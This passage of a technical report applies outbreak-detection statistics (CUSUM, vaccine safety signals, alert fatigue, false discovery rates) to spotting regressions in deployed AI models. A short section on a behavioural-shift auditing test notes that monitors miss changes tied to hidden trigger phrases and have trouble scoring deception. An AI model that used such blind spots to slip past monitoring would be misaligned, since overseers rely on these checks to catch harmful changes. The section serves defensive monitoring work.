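| CUSUM, 28-day baseline | 15 of 15 | 9 | 14 of 15 |
| CUSUM, 56-day baseline | 14 of 15 | 4 | 12 of 15 |

CUSUM with a 28-day baseline detected every outbreak at the higher false-alarm rate. The EARS detectors tended to raise an alarm either on the first day of an outbreak or not at all in the first week, whereas CUSUM often needed a few days to accumulate evidence.

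The totals for the EARS detectors are less impressive than they look, because the outbreaks were long. The outbreaks covered about half of the 14-year record, so they lasted more than five months on average. A detector that raised an alarm at random on one day in 200 could have caught as many as about half of them, which is roughly what C1 achieved.

The stricter threshold made false alarms five times rarer, but it also raised the median delay of the 28-day CUSUM from 5 days to 16.5. In theory, a fivefold reduction in false alarms adds that much delay only when each day provides very little evidence. This was often the case here, because the outbreaks began with two to four cases a day. A provider would face the same problem when monitoring for rare complaints.

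Ross River virus was a favourable test because there were few cases between outbreaks and many during the largest ones. The epidemiologists also identified the outbreaks partly by looking at graphs of the same counts, so they would have missed any outbreak too small to see on a graph. With only 15 outbreaks, the difference between finding nine and finding six in the first week could easily be due to chance.

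*FluBreaks* (Pervaiz et al., 2012) tested detectors on Google Flu Trends estimates, which were based on searches, and compared the alarms with epidemics that two epidemiologists had marked in official data. Like data from AI users, the searches were generated by people for their own purposes. Detectors based on the Poisson model had a true-positive rate of 99%, a false-positive rate of 28% and an early-alarm rate of 76%. Negative binomial detectors showed the familiar trade-off between speed and false alarms, with a lower false-positive rate of 18% but also a lower early-alarm rate of 55%.

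The study appeared in October 2012, just before the winter in which Google's flu estimate reached double the official figure. Its data covered 2003 to 2011 and contained little sign of that failure. Good performance on past data gives little assurance that a detector will still work when people's behaviour changes, and the behaviour of an AI provider's users may change faster than that of people searching for flu symptoms.

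### New York's emergency departments

Some of the most discouraging evidence comes from a system in daily use. Balter, Weiss and colleagues, in *Three Years of Emergency Department Gastrointestinal Syndromic Surveillance in New York City*, reviewed all 98 citywide and 138 local signals for vomiting or diarrhoea from November 2001 to August 2004.

Seventy-three of the citywide signals came during the annual waves of norovirus and rotavirus. Another citywide rise, after the blackout of August 2003, probably reflected real illness, though nobody found the cause. Staff linked none of the other citywide signals and none of the 138 local signals to an outbreak. Some of the local signals may still have been real. Medical records contained little about what patients had eaten, doctors ordered few laboratory tests, and staff documented only 20 investigations.

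The missed outbreaks are stronger evidence. Over the same period, the health department investigated 49 gastrointestinal outbreaks that each affected more than ten people, and the surveillance system detected none. Most of the reasons for these misses have close equivalents in an AI service.

| Why the system missed the outbreak | Outbreaks | Equivalent for an AI provider |
|---|---|---|
| Few or no patients went to an emergency department | 36 | Users don't complain |
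| Many patients were visitors who left the city before they fell ill | 2 | Users complain to the company whose app runs on the model |
| Patients went to hospitals outside the system | 3 | The product has no feedback button |
| Patients arrived over several days or weeks | 3 | The regression affects a few users at a time |
| Clerks recorded a group label, such as "school incident" | 2 | The classifier can't place the complaints |

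In two of the remaining three outbreaks, several of these problems occurred together. A better statistical method would have helped with only a few of the 49, because most of the patients never appeared in the data.

About 150 children at one school fell ill, and 65 of them went to a single emergency department that did not send data to the city. A doctor there reported the outbreak the same day. Balter and colleagues later added the hospital's records and reran the analysis. This produced a highly significant signal of six diarrhoea visits from one ZIP code, where the expected number was 0.2. But 24 of the 138 local signals had ranked higher, so staff probably wouldn't have investigated it.

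The signal was weak partly because the system counted vomiting and diarrhoea separately and combined all ages. An analysis of children aged 5 to 17 gave stronger signals on the first and second days. But running every combination of four age groups and three symptom categories would have added 296 signals a year to the roughly 86 the system already produced.

The same system could detect modest citywide rises. In February 2004, it flagged two days with 1,803 vomiting visits, 21% more than expected, and 942 diarrhoea visits, 29% more. Laboratory results pointed to norovirus six weeks later. AI regressions that affect all users equally would be more like this citywide rise than like the school outbreak.

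### Vaccine monitoring

The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a US system for monitoring vaccines, uses the medical records of several large health care organisations. It doesn't depend on patients to report side effects, so it should miss fewer of them. Its researchers use a method called rapid cycle analysis. Every week, they count chosen illnesses among vaccinated people and compare the counts with past rates or with a similar group. They use sequential tests, which are related to CUSUM and allow for repeated looks at the data.

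*Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) describes a system that monitored five vaccines for three years in a population of 9.2 million, checking each vaccine for five to seven possible harms. The system produced ten signals. One was real and led to a change in national vaccination policy. The other nine were spurious, so the positive predictive value was 10%. If each spurious signal came from a different pair of vaccine and possible harm, between a quarter and two-fifths of the pairs with no real link raised a false alarm.

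Besides chance, the causes included inaccurate background rates, unsuitable comparison groups, errors in medical records, and changes over time in how doctors coded a diagnosis or how common an illness was. A provider could have all of these problems with AI complaints. A change in diagnostic coding, for example, has the same effect as a change in the complaint classifier.

The one real signal was evidently an increased risk of seizures after a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025), a review by Pfizer employees, describes that finding as an early success, after which officials recommended separate injections. The review also describes a false alarm soon after the launch of Shingrix, a shingles vaccine, when the risk of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, appeared to be five times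 normal. The excess did not last. Gandhi and colleagues note that the first people to get a new vaccine tend to be at higher risk of illness anyway. The first people to try a new AI model are also unusual, and may give it harder tasks or complain more readily.

### A stroke signal after COVID-19 boosters

In late 2022, the Datalink produced a signal for strokes caused by blocked arteries among people aged 65 and over who had received Pfizer's updated COVID-19 booster. It compared strokes in the first three weeks after the injection with strokes in the next three weeks, matching people by calendar date, age, sex, ethnicity and health care organisation. This resembles comparing users who have just received an AI update with those who received it a few weeks earlier.

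At first, the rate of strokes was 1.92 times as high in the earlier period as in the later one. *COVID-19 mRNA bivalent booster vaccine safety* (Shimabukuro, 2023), a presentation by the head of the US vaccine safety office, reports that the ratio had fallen to 1.36 by February 2023. Some decline is normal after an alarm, because detectors are more likely to go off when chance has pushed a count up. An AI provider should likewise expect its first estimate of a regression's size to be too high.

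Investigators then compared the rate in each period with the rate among people who were eligible for the booster but hadn't had it. The rate was almost normal in the first three weeks, at 1.07 times that of the unboosted group, and unusually low in the next three, at 0.76 times. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 1.4, so the dip in the second period, which served as the comparison, could account for nearly all of the apparent excess, though nobody knew why it had occurred.

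The system was also tracking 23 illnesses for two vaccines in at least two age groups, or roughly 90 combinations. With a signal threshold of p < 0.01, one false signal would be unsurprising. American and foreign monitoring systems that used other data did not find the same problem. A later study of 4,933 strokes, *Ischemic Stroke After Bivalent COVID-19 Vaccination*, found no increased risk within three weeks of either vaccine, though another comparison in the study found an elevated risk.

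Pink Sheet's *Reassuring Safety Inquiry But Botched Comms Leads To Mixed Headlines* cites a report that the Datalink had detected the signal in late November. The government did not announce it until January 13.

### Testing a detector on harmless outcomes

*Vaccine Safety Surveillance Using Routinely Collected Healthcare Data* (Schuemie, Arshad and colleagues, 2022) measured how often vaccine surveillance raises false alarms. The study applied 25 variations of the standard methods to past flu, shingles and other vaccinations in four American databases, using 93 negative controls, which are outcomes that the vaccines were not thought to cause.

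Most methods raised false alarms on the negative controls far more often than their stated error rates allowed. Adjusting for age and sex was usually not enough, because vaccinated and unvaccinated people differ in other ways. Using the negative controls to estimate each method's typical bias, and then widening its margins of error, restored the intended error rate but made the methods miss more real effects. The plan was to measure how long each method took to detect 80% of simulated harms, but almost none reached that level during the study, so the researchers used 50% instead.

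Negative controls would be easy to adopt in AI monitoring. A provider could track complaints that a model update is very unlikely to affect, such as those about invoices or lost passwords. With 40 such categories and a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate, it would expect two false alarms after an update. If eight categories trigger alarms, the real false-alarm rate is closer to 20%, perhaps because publicity has made people complain more about everything. The provider should then require stronger evidence before blaming the model for a rise in complaints about coding.

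### The dispute over early warning

Jackson and colleagues argue that their detectors reliably caught only the outbreaks that a doctor, or an epidemiologist looking at a graph, would probably notice anyway. Balter and colleagues concluded that a New York system designed for early warning had worked more as a backup to ordinary reporting.

Myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination is a more recent example. Individual case reports from Israel and the United States gave the first indication, according to *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making*. Statistics were also very important, but they came later, when analysts compared the number of cases with the number expected and systems such as the Datalink provided further evidence.

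*Early Detection and Monitoring of Gastrointestinal Infections Using Syndromic Surveillance*, a systematic review of 29 studies, concludes that surveillance can be effective for both early detection and routine monitoring, although about a quarter of the studies were inconclusive. Much of the disagreement over effectiveness seems to be about what counts as success. In *Evaluation of the Connecticut Hospital Emergency Department Syndromic Surveillance System*, Connecticut's health department accepts earlier findings that emergency-department data are not useful for detecting gastrointestinal outbreaks early, but notes that the data have helped track seasonal norovirus.

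Defenders of these systems also say they can reassure people when there is no outbreak. New York's system showed no citywide excess of acute illness during the anthrax attacks of 2001 or the Republican convention of 2004. The Datalink provided more specific reassurance in 2005, when voluntary reports of Guillain–Barré syndrome rose after the launch of Menactra, a meningitis vaccine. Rapid cycle analysis found no association between the vaccine and the syndrome, and vaccination continued. An AI provider could similarly use a random sample of conversations to check whether a rise in user complaints reflects a real regression.

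The more sensitive a detector is, the more reassuring it is when it raises no alarm. Suppose staff think there is a 20% chance that an update caused a regression, and a detector with a 10% chance of a false alarm raises no alarm. The chance of a regression falls only to about 11% if the detector catches 54% of regressions, but to about 1% if it catches 95%. The absence of an alarm from New York's system could reasonably rule out a large citywide epidemic, but it was almost no evidence against an outbreak at a restaurant or a school.

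The critics have the stronger argument about small, local outbreaks, where the New York record is very poor. The value of an alarm about a widespread rise depends largely on what anyone can do in response. Balter and colleagues point out that the city can do little about norovirus except advise people to wash their hands and keep sick children at home. An AI provider can often restore the previous version of a model within hours, so the same few days of warning would be much more useful.

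### Applying the results to AI

None of these studies used complaints about AI, but some of their findings should carry over because those findings depend on the arithmetic of daily counts. Detectors that adjust for day of the week and growth should still outperform those that don't, and a baseline of about a month should usually work better than a one-week baseline.

The percentages are much less transferable. Jackson and colleagues' 54% depends on the mixture of outbreaks they chose, many of them tiny or spread over weeks. The Datalink's 10% depends on how rarely a vaccine causes a serious harm that trials have missed. Regressions after AI updates are probably more common than such harms, which would make a larger share of alarms real.

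Doctors can also spot an outbreak before a detector flags it, and they have no exact counterpart in AI. The doctor who reported the school outbreak had seen dozens of sick children in one day and could recognise a pattern, whereas an AI user normally sees only their own conversations. Support staff and public forums bring some complaints together, but mostly the ones that are easy to describe, so people are less likely to spot a subtle fault before it shows up in a count of complaints.

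## Alert fatigue and the confirmation of alarms

A detector that gives one false alarm every 100 days on each series would give 120 false alarms a day across 12,000 series, about the number that the English system monitors. An AI provider with thousands of series could get a similar number of false alarms, and its staff would have to decide which alarms to investigate.

### How many alarms are real

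Suppose a provider has four regressions a year and its detectors catch 54% of them, the detection rate of the best detector in the Seattle test. The provider then gets about 2.2 real alarms a year regardless of how many series it monitors, but each series adds 3.65 false alarms a year.

| Series monitored | False alarms per year | Real alarms per year | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
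| 1 | 3.65 | 2.2 | 37% |
| 10 | 36.5 | 2.2 | 6% |
| 100 | 365 | 2.2 | 0.6% |
| 12,000 | 43,800 | 2.2 | 0.005% |

The table is calculated as if each regression raised complaints in only one series and set off one alarm, and as if false alarms arrived at a steady rate all year. A broad regression would affect many series, which would make it easier to catch, and a cluster of alarms on one day would be evidence of one. The positive predictive value falls because finer categories add series without adding regressions. It would stay at 37% if every extra series brought four regressions of its own.

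The English system's actual workload is close to this calculation. *Machine learning to refine decision making within a syndromic surveillance service* reports about 100 alarms a day. Of 67,505 alarms between August 2013 and October 2015, epidemiologists issued a public health alert for 62 (0.1%) and continued to monitor 380 (0.6%). Not all the others were due to chance, since an alarm about flu in January, for example, may reflect a real rise that everyone already knows about.

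A much stricter threshold can keep false alarms in the minority. England's national system for monitoring hospital deaths tracked 16,470 series, one for each of 122 diagnosis and procedure groups at each of 135 hospital trusts. According to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, each series had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in a year. Across all the series, chance alone could produce up to 17 alarms a year, or 49 over three years. The system raised 255 alarms in the study period, so chance might explain about 19% of them.

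Such a strict detector will miss some real problems or find them late. For a provider that uses CUSUM, the added delay depends on the size of the regression. To get back to 37% with 100 series, the provider would have to limit each series to one false alarm in 10,000 days. According to the formula for CUSUM's delay, this limit adds about two days to detection when reports rise from 20 to 30 a day, and about eight days when they rise only to 25.

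### Fatigue and reasonable dismissal

The Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University collects public health data from across the United States, and its reviewers look for outbreaks and errors in up to five million data points a day. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the group tried ordinary alarms based on a moving baseline, the system produced tens of thousands of alerts a day. Reviewers abandoned it and went back to reading charts by hand, guided by intuition and news reports. They then missed important events, especially in smaller regions.

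Reviewers also could not tell whether a run of unremarkable alerts meant a calm day or badly set thresholds. Other health departments have had similar trouble. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2019 article on what to do with 35,000 statistical alerts a week.

Ignoring alarms is sometimes the right decision. Suppose checking an alarm takes an engineer an hour, and catching a regression early saves the equivalent of 100 hours of work. Checking an alarm with a 37% chance of being real then saves 37 hours on average, while checking one with a 0.6% chance saves only 0.6 hours, less than the check takes. Skipping alarms that weak is reasonable, but an engineer with alert fatigue also skips a strong alarm because the last 200 were false. Telling staff to be more diligent might help a little with fatigue, but it would waste their time if most of the alarms really are worthless.

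The Delphi reviewers probably had both problems. The evidence is mostly qualitative, and Joshi and colleagues did not measure how reviewers' responses to equally strong alerts changed as the number of alerts grew. A provider could measure this by planting artificial alarms among the real ones. If staff investigated 90% of strong planted alarms on quiet days and 50% on busy days, the difference would be due to workload, not alarm quality.

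The English records contain only a hint of such an effect. The final decision on an alarm was associated with the day of the week, and at most weakly with the analyst's experience. Workload might explain the day-of-week association, since Mondays may be busier, but so might the data, which differ by day because one source covers only ordinary surgery hours.

### Assessing alarms in stages

English officials developed a formal way to assess alarms for the 2012 Olympic and Paralympic Games. *Novel public health risk assessment process developed to support syndromic surveillance* (Smith, Elliot and colleagues, 2016) reports that 350,674 signals produced 4,118 statistical alarms between July 2 and September 12. Staff passed on 122 alerts to the directors of the Olympic response, who therefore saw fewer than two a day on average instead of 56 alarms. About 3% of alarms became alerts during the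 Games, compared with 0.1% in the later records, probably because staff were more willing to mention anything unusual while the Games were on.

The process became routine after the Games. *Beyond aberration detection* (Morbey, 2016) describes a typical Monday. Staff check data quality before the detector runs, then rank the alarms by priority, and finally assess the risk. A provider should probably also check its data first, because a broken feedback button or a new complaint classifier can set off hundreds of alarms at once.

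In the first stage of the risk assessment, an analyst answers four questions about each alarm and scores each answer from 0 to 3. If the total is high enough, a consultant epidemiologist usually considers four more questions in the second stage.

| Stage | Question in England | Possible equivalent for an AI provider |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How large is the excess? | The same |
| 1 | Is the alarm a repeat? | The same |
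| 1 | Do several surveillance systems show it? | Are thumbs-down ratings, support tickets and public posts all rising? |
| 1 | Does it run against the national trend? | Is this product getting worse while the others are stable? |
| 2 | Does it run against the seasonal trend? | Is it unusual compared with earlier launches? |
| 2 | Is there an odd geographical cluster? | Does it affect one group of servers? |
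| 2 | Does it centre on one age group? | Does it centre on one kind of user or task? |
| 2 | Are the cases unusually severe? | Are the reported failures unusually harmful? |

The first stage does most of the filtering. The records contain second-stage answers for only about 570 of the 67,505 alarms. Alarms that became alerts had an average first-stage score of 6.8 out of 12, compared with 5.0 for alarms that led to no action, so many of the scores must have overlapped, and the score alone does not determine which alarms become alerts.

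The English study also tested whether software could make the final decision. A naive Bayes classifier, which treats each piece of information about an alarm as independent evidence, picked out 864 alarms, including 365 of the 442 that epidemiologists had acted on. Its 99.1% accuracy means little, because ignoring every alarm would have been right 99.3% of the time.

Even the figure of 365 makes the classifier look better than it was. Two of its most informative inputs were the second-stage score and whether the analyst had called in a consultant. It was partly predicting human decisions from earlier human decisions, so it could not have done the first reading itself. The records also contain only the epidemiologists' decisions, some of which may have been wrong. The researchers recommend the classifier as an aid for staff, particularly new analysts, who could see what their predecessors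 did with similar alarms.

### Limiting the share of false alarms

Another approach is to set the threshold for all series together each day. The false discovery rate is the expected share of flagged series in which nothing has really changed. The usual way to limit it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It starts with a p-value for each series, the probability of a count at least as high as today's if nothing has changed, and ranks the series from the lowest p-value to the highest. It then finds the last series in the list for which:

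p-value ≤ rank × q ÷ number of series

Here q is the acceptable false discovery rate. The procedure flags that series and every series above it. Suppose a provider monitors 1,000 series and chooses a q of 10%. These are the five lowest p-values:

| Rank | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00002 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.00009 | 0.0002 |
| 3 | 0.00028 | 0.0003 |
| 4 | 0.00060 | 0.0004 |
| 5 | 0.00210 | 0.0005 |

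If no later series meets its limit, the procedure flags the first three. A fixed threshold of 0.01 would flag about ten series by chance on an ordinary day. The stricter Bonferroni correction would flag only the first two.

The procedure helps most when several series have really changed, as they might after a major release, and much less when regressions are rare. On a day when nothing is wrong, every flag is false, and a q of 10% allows at least one flag on about 10% of such days. The provider would therefore see about 36 days of false alarms a year and 2.2 days of real ones, so only about 6% of the days with flags would involve a regression. To raise that share to half, the provider would have to lower the daily q to about 0.6%, and would then catch fewer regressions.

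### Ranking in place of thresholds

After its alarms failed, the Delphi group replaced them with a ranked list. The reviewer starts with the most surprising data point and works down until the points stop being interesting or time runs out. Nobody has to choose a threshold, and the number of series doesn't determine the workload.

To rank points from very different series, the software has to put them on a common scale. Joshi, Mazaitis and colleagues, in *Computationally Assisted Quality Control for Public Health Data Streams*, explain how an earlier version did this:

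1. Correct the past data for weekday effects, and replace impossible values and obvious outliers.
2. Predict today's count from the previous seven days.
3. Calculate how improbable the actual count would be if the prediction were right.
4. Compare the result with the usual errors for that series.

The last step is the important one because a large error means little in a series that the software always predicts badly. The same error goes near the top of the list if the series is normally predictable.

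In *Reducing Alert Fatigue Through AI Ranking*, Joshi, Gormley and colleagues tested the newer system for three months with the group's three reviewers. They registered the design in advance and improved the display in phases of three to four weeks, adding first filters, then a map and summaries of where the surprising points were, and finally a history of how each score had changed as the data were revised. Reviewers recorded up to 49 events in a session, compared with one or two using the old charts. They recorded 54 times as many events per minute.

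This gain is relative to the manual charts that reviewers had used since giving up on alerts, although the paper presents it as a gain over traditional alert-based methods. Nobody measured how fast reviewers would have been with a well-tuned list of alarms. They were also five times as fast as they had been with an earlier prototype, a bare ranked list. This suggests that ranking alone made them about 11 times as fast as they were with the charts, and that the better display accounted for the remaining gain. There was no control group, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The events included data errors as well as outbreaks, and the study did not test whether reviewers found outbreaks sooner.

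Ranking has its own weaknesses. Joshi and colleagues expect reviewers to misjudge few of the events they see, but to miss many others because they never see them. A reviewer who finds several dull items at the top may stop too soon. A ranked list also always has a top item, even when nothing is wrong. An AI provider could decide in advance to check, say, the first ten items every day, and show each item's score next to its rank so that staff can recognise a quiet day.

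### Replaying reported prompts

A health department confirms an outbreak with laboratory tests, and an AI provider can confirm a regression by testing the model directly, which is usually faster and cheaper. The most obvious test is to run the prompts from the user reports on both the old and new versions.

This test can easily mislead, because people report a prompt only after the model has failed on it. Suppose the two versions are equally good, and each fails independently on 5% of prompts. The new version will fail on nearly all the prompts that users report after the update, while the old version will handle about 95% of them correctly. Engineers will then see what looks like a large regression, even though the update didn't make the model worse overall.

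One solution is to also replay complaints from before the update. If the versions are equally good, the new one will look better on those complaints by about as much as the old one does on complaints from after the update. Another is to replay a random sample of conversations that nobody reported, as OpenAI does when it simulates deployment before a release, although privacy rules may limit access to them. The engineers should also run each prompt several times on each version, and whoever judges the answers should not know which version produced them.

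Repetition is necessary because language models rarely give the same answer twice. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment on code generation in which repeated requests for the same task gave no identical test results in 60–70% of cases. Turning off the deliberate randomness in a model's choice of words reduces the variation but doesn't eliminate it.

### Testing for a change in behaviour

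A provider can also run a fixed set of test questions on the live service every day, which avoids the selection problem because the questions do not depend on complaints. But detecting a small decline takes many questions. If a model's true score falls from 80% to 77%, about the size of the drop that Anthropic eventually found from its limit on response length, the provider needs about 2,300 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it with a 5% risk of a false positive. Detecting a fall to 60% takes only about 60 answers from each version. Using the same questions for both versions reduces these numbers somewhat.

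Fixed tests also become less useful over time. Dima and colleagues point out that public test questions may have been in a model's training data, so a good score may reflect memory. They suggest instead comparing the style of large samples of text, using measures such as variety of vocabulary and emotional tone. These measures distinguished five older OpenAI models, but a change in style is weak evidence that the answers have become worse.

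A sequential test saves effort by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, designed one that works by betting:

1. Send the same prompt to the old and new versions.
2. Score both answers between 0 and 1 for one behaviour, such as toxicity.
3. Multiply the wealth, which starts at 1, by (1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)) ÷ e^ε.
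4. Declare a change if the wealth reaches 20. Otherwise, update φ and go back to step 1.

φ is a small neural network that learns from the earlier answers which scores are more typical of the old version, and ε is a tolerance for changes too small to matter. With a threshold of 20, the chance of ever wrongly declaring a change is at most 5%. Because the old version answers the same prompts, this test doesn't need the calibration set that Zhou and colleagues' single-stream monitor requires.

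Suppose the new version is worse than the old one on 20% of prompts, better on 10% and equal on the rest. The bet multiplies the wealth by 1.3 when the new version is worse and by 0.7 when it is better. On average, the wealth grows by about 1.7% per prompt and reaches 20 after about 180 prompts. With a tolerance of 0.01, the growth falls to about 0.7% per prompt, and the test needs about 440 prompts.

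Richter and colleagues tried the test on three open-weight models after removing their safety training to various degrees. It detected even the smallest of these changes almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, and larger changes with fewer prompts. When they compared two copies of the same model, the test gave false positives less than 5% of the time. In another experiment, they trained a model on unrelated tasks and checked whether it had become more toxic. The most toxic version, trained on tasks such as describing code and detecting stereotypes, was more toxic than a model deliberately trained to refuse less.

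Richter and colleagues chose the tolerance by measuring how much the scores moved after a harmless change, such as different settings for randomness. A provider will usually need some tolerance, because almost every update changes behaviour a little. The test also doesn't distinguish regressions from improvements, so someone still has to look at the scores to see which occurred. In a translation experiment, about 100 prompts were enough to separate two models, but the second model was the better translator.

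How much a positive test result means depends on how likely the alarm was to be real beforehand. If a test detects 80% of regressions and has a 5% false-positive rate, a positive result multiplies the odds of a regression by 16. This raises an alarm with a 37% chance of being real to about 90%, but one with a 0.6% chance to only about 9%. The provider can require stronger evidence by raising the wealth threshold from 20 to 1,000, which reduces the risk of a false positive to 0.1%. If the test still detected 80% of regressions, a positive result would make even the weaker alarm about 83% likely to be real. This takes about 2.3 times as many prompts, but that is much less work than investigating hundreds of alarms by hand.

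### Cheap tests for any change

Customers and regulators often can't run the old version, and may not know whether the model has changed. Newer methods test only whether it has changed, at very low cost. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a test that sends the model a single letter, "x", and records the probabilities it assigns to the possible first words of its reply. The test detected changes as small as one step of further training. At GPT-4.1 prices, testing a model every hour would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two earlier methods.

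The probabilities vary slightly even when the model stays the same, so the test compares averages over many requests. To limit false alarms in their hourly tests, the researchers flagged a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its usual level. They then asked some of the providers what had happened. Two did not reply, and two said they could not share details.

Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, return these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need them. With random sampling turned off, a model should always choose its most probable next word. But for a few inputs, two words are almost tied, and tiny numerical differences decide which one appears each time. If the model changes even slightly,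 the tie usually breaks and the same word appears every time.

The method first tries random inputs three times each to find those on which the model is tied between two words. It then repeats these inputs regularly and checks whether both words still appear. Even if a tie is unbroken, all three answers will match by chance a quarter of the time, so the method combines results from five inputs. In laboratory tests, it distinguished changed from unchanged models about as well as the best method that uses probabilities, at roughly a thirtieth of the cost of other methods that see only the text.

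Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI, a company that hosts open-weight models. Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger model. The other seven had no direct confirmation, although an announcement about another model may explain two of them.

A provider knows when it updates a model, so a test for any change is most useful on days when it has deliberately changed nothing. A positive result then points to a hardware or configuration fault, and would make a rise in complaints that day much more credible. But the test would often miss a fault that affects few requests, such as Anthropic's routing error, which initially affected 0.8% of requests. A check that sends 15 requests, three for each of five inputs, would have had only about an 11% chance of reaching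 a misconfigured server at all, and one odd answer would not have been enough to trigger an alarm.

### Why a real regression may not reproduce

A replay that doesn't reproduce the problem is weak evidence that a complaint was mistaken, because the replayed request may have reached a healthy server by chance. If 0.8% of requests go wrong, 100 independent replays have a 45% chance of all going right. When routing is sticky, as it was at Anthropic, replays are not independent, and a test account that starts on a healthy server may never reach a faulty one.

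Whether an engineer can reproduce a fault also depends on the conditions under which the request ran. *Log Probability Tracking* notes that providers process requests in batches, and that the other requests in a batch can slightly alter the calculation. Identical requests may also run on different hardware. A fault that depends on heavy traffic or a particular chip may therefore not appear when an engineer replays the prompt on a test machine with little traffic. Anthropic could not reproduce the Claude Code caching bug at first because unrelated experiments were hiding it.

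Sometimes a report doesn't contain enough information to reproduce the fault. The fault may depend on an earlier conversation, a saved preference or the state of a programmer's files, none of which is in the final prompt. An agent that searched the web may find different pages when the prompt is run again. To make replay possible, the feedback system would have to save, with the user's permission, the full context, the exact version of every component and the server's identity.

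Finally, the test may measure the wrong thing. Richter and colleagues warn that their method needs a reliable score for the behaviour being tested, which is hard to design for problems such as deception. It can also miss a change that appears only on rare prompts, such as those containing a hidden trigger phrase. Zhou and colleagues add that a language model asked to explain a change may name a feature that merely accompanied it, so an expert should check the explanation.

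Suppose an alarm has a 37% chance of being real and the replay would reproduce only half of all real regressions. If the replay finds nothing, the chance falls to about 23%. That may justify lowering the alarm's priority, but not closing the case.

### Needless and late rollbacks

A provider may have to decide whether to roll back an update while the fault is still unconfirmed. A needless rollback deprives users of whatever the update improved, and may reopen a security hole or restore an older fault. The provider then has to release the update again, which brings more complaints. If the provider waits, the regression stays in place while engineers investigate.

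Let N be the cost of a needless rollback and L the extra harm done by waiting for confirmation. Rolling back at once is the better choice if the probability of a regression is greater than:

N ÷ (N + L)

Suppose a working update improves 5,000 conversations a day, a regression spoils 20,000 a day, and confirming an alarm takes three days. Rolling back a working update during that time would lose 15,000 improved conversations, while leaving a real regression in place would spoil 60,000. Rolling back immediately is therefore better when the chance of a real regression exceeds 15,000 ÷ 75,000, or 20%, so an alarm with a 37% chance of being real justifies an immediate rollback.

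Withdrawing and restoring the update may itself be disruptive. If that disruption is as bad as 30,000 spoiled conversations, the threshold rises to 43%, and the provider should confirm the fault first. Counting conversations also treats all failures as equally serious. A small chance that the model is encouraging people to stop taking their medicine could justify a rollback even when a larger chance of clumsy formatting would not.

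Providers can lower the threshold for acting on an alarm by making rollbacks quick and easy. In the GPT-4o case, editing the system prompt was quicker than restoring the old model. Anthropic's precautionary rollback for Sonnet 4 was presumably an easy decision, because the company had already confirmed the compiler bug in other models and risked little by rolling back.

The provider can also return a random half of its users to the old version. If the update has raised complaints from 20 to 30 a day, the half on the old version should send about 10 a day and the other half about 15. If the counts are Poisson, the expected difference between the two totals reaches two standard deviations after about four days. It takes longer if complaints are overdispersed. During the test, a regression would affect only the half still on the new version, who would also keep any improvement.

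## Detection times an AI service could expect

How long a provider waits for an alarm depends on how far the regression raises the count, how much the count varies on ordinary days, and what the provider records with each report. Without published daily counts of complaints, any estimate has to start from assumptions. These are modelled on the Claude routing error of August 2025:

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
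|---|---|---|
| User reports on an ordinary day | 1,000 | Invented round number |
| False alarms | One a year | The provider's choice |
| Requests affected | 0.8% | Anthropic's figure for the first weeks of the error |
| Chance of a report from an affected request, compared with an ordinary one | 10 times | Guess |
| Variance of the daily total | Equal to the mean, or 50 times the mean | One optimistic case and one pessimistic case |

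### What the total can show

An affected request produces as many reports as ten ordinary ones, so total reports rise by 0.8% × 9, or 7.2%, from 1,000 to 1,072 a day. If reports are independent, the formula for CUSUM's delay gives:

evidence per day = 1,072 × ln(1.072) − 72 = 2.53

delay = ln(365) ÷ 2.53 = 5.90 ÷ 2.53 = 2.3 days

If the variance is 50 times the mean, each day provides about a fiftieth as much evidence, and the detection delay grows to 117 days. The daily total then has a standard deviation of 224 reports, about three times the 72 extra reports to be detected.

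This difference is unimportant for a larger fault. If 16% of requests go wrong, reports rise to 2,440 a day and the alarm comes within a day in both cases. The real routing error reached 16% only in its worst hour. At a daily average of 5%, the alarm takes about three days in the pessimistic case.

These figures are for the best possible detector with a perfectly known baseline, so a real one would usually be slower.

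### Evidence on how much feedback varies

The best public data on AI feedback suggest that a variance of 50 times the mean is plausible. Sharma and colleagues give the share of thumbs-up ratings in monthly samples of about 42,857 rated Claude conversations from October 2024 to October 2025. If every rating had the same chance of being positive, this share would typically change by about 0.3 percentage points from one month to the next. It changed by about 2 points, which makes the variance roughly 50 times what chance would produce.

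Some of that movement was probably real improvement, since Anthropic released several models during the year. The data are also monthly shares rather than daily counts, so they support the assumption only loosely. The share of thumbs-down ratings typically moved by about 10% of its own value each month, and a detector meant to catch a 7% rise has to work despite such movements, whatever their cause.

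In the same data, which also cover the routing error, thumbs-down ratings made up 16.3% of the sample in July 2025, 16.5% in August, 18.8% in September and 16.3% in October. The error was active for nearly all of August, but the share rose only 0.2 percentage points that month. The September rise could reflect the other bugs, the publicity or something unrelated, and the share had risen just as much in November 2024. Nobody could have identified the routing error from these monthly figures.

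### Giving the update to half the users

Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, recall an experiment that the statistician Abraham Wald described in 1947. Someone fires two versions of a gun at a target on a windy day. The wind changes the chance of a hit from shot to shot, but it affects both guns equally if they fire at the same moment, so the version with more hits is probably better.

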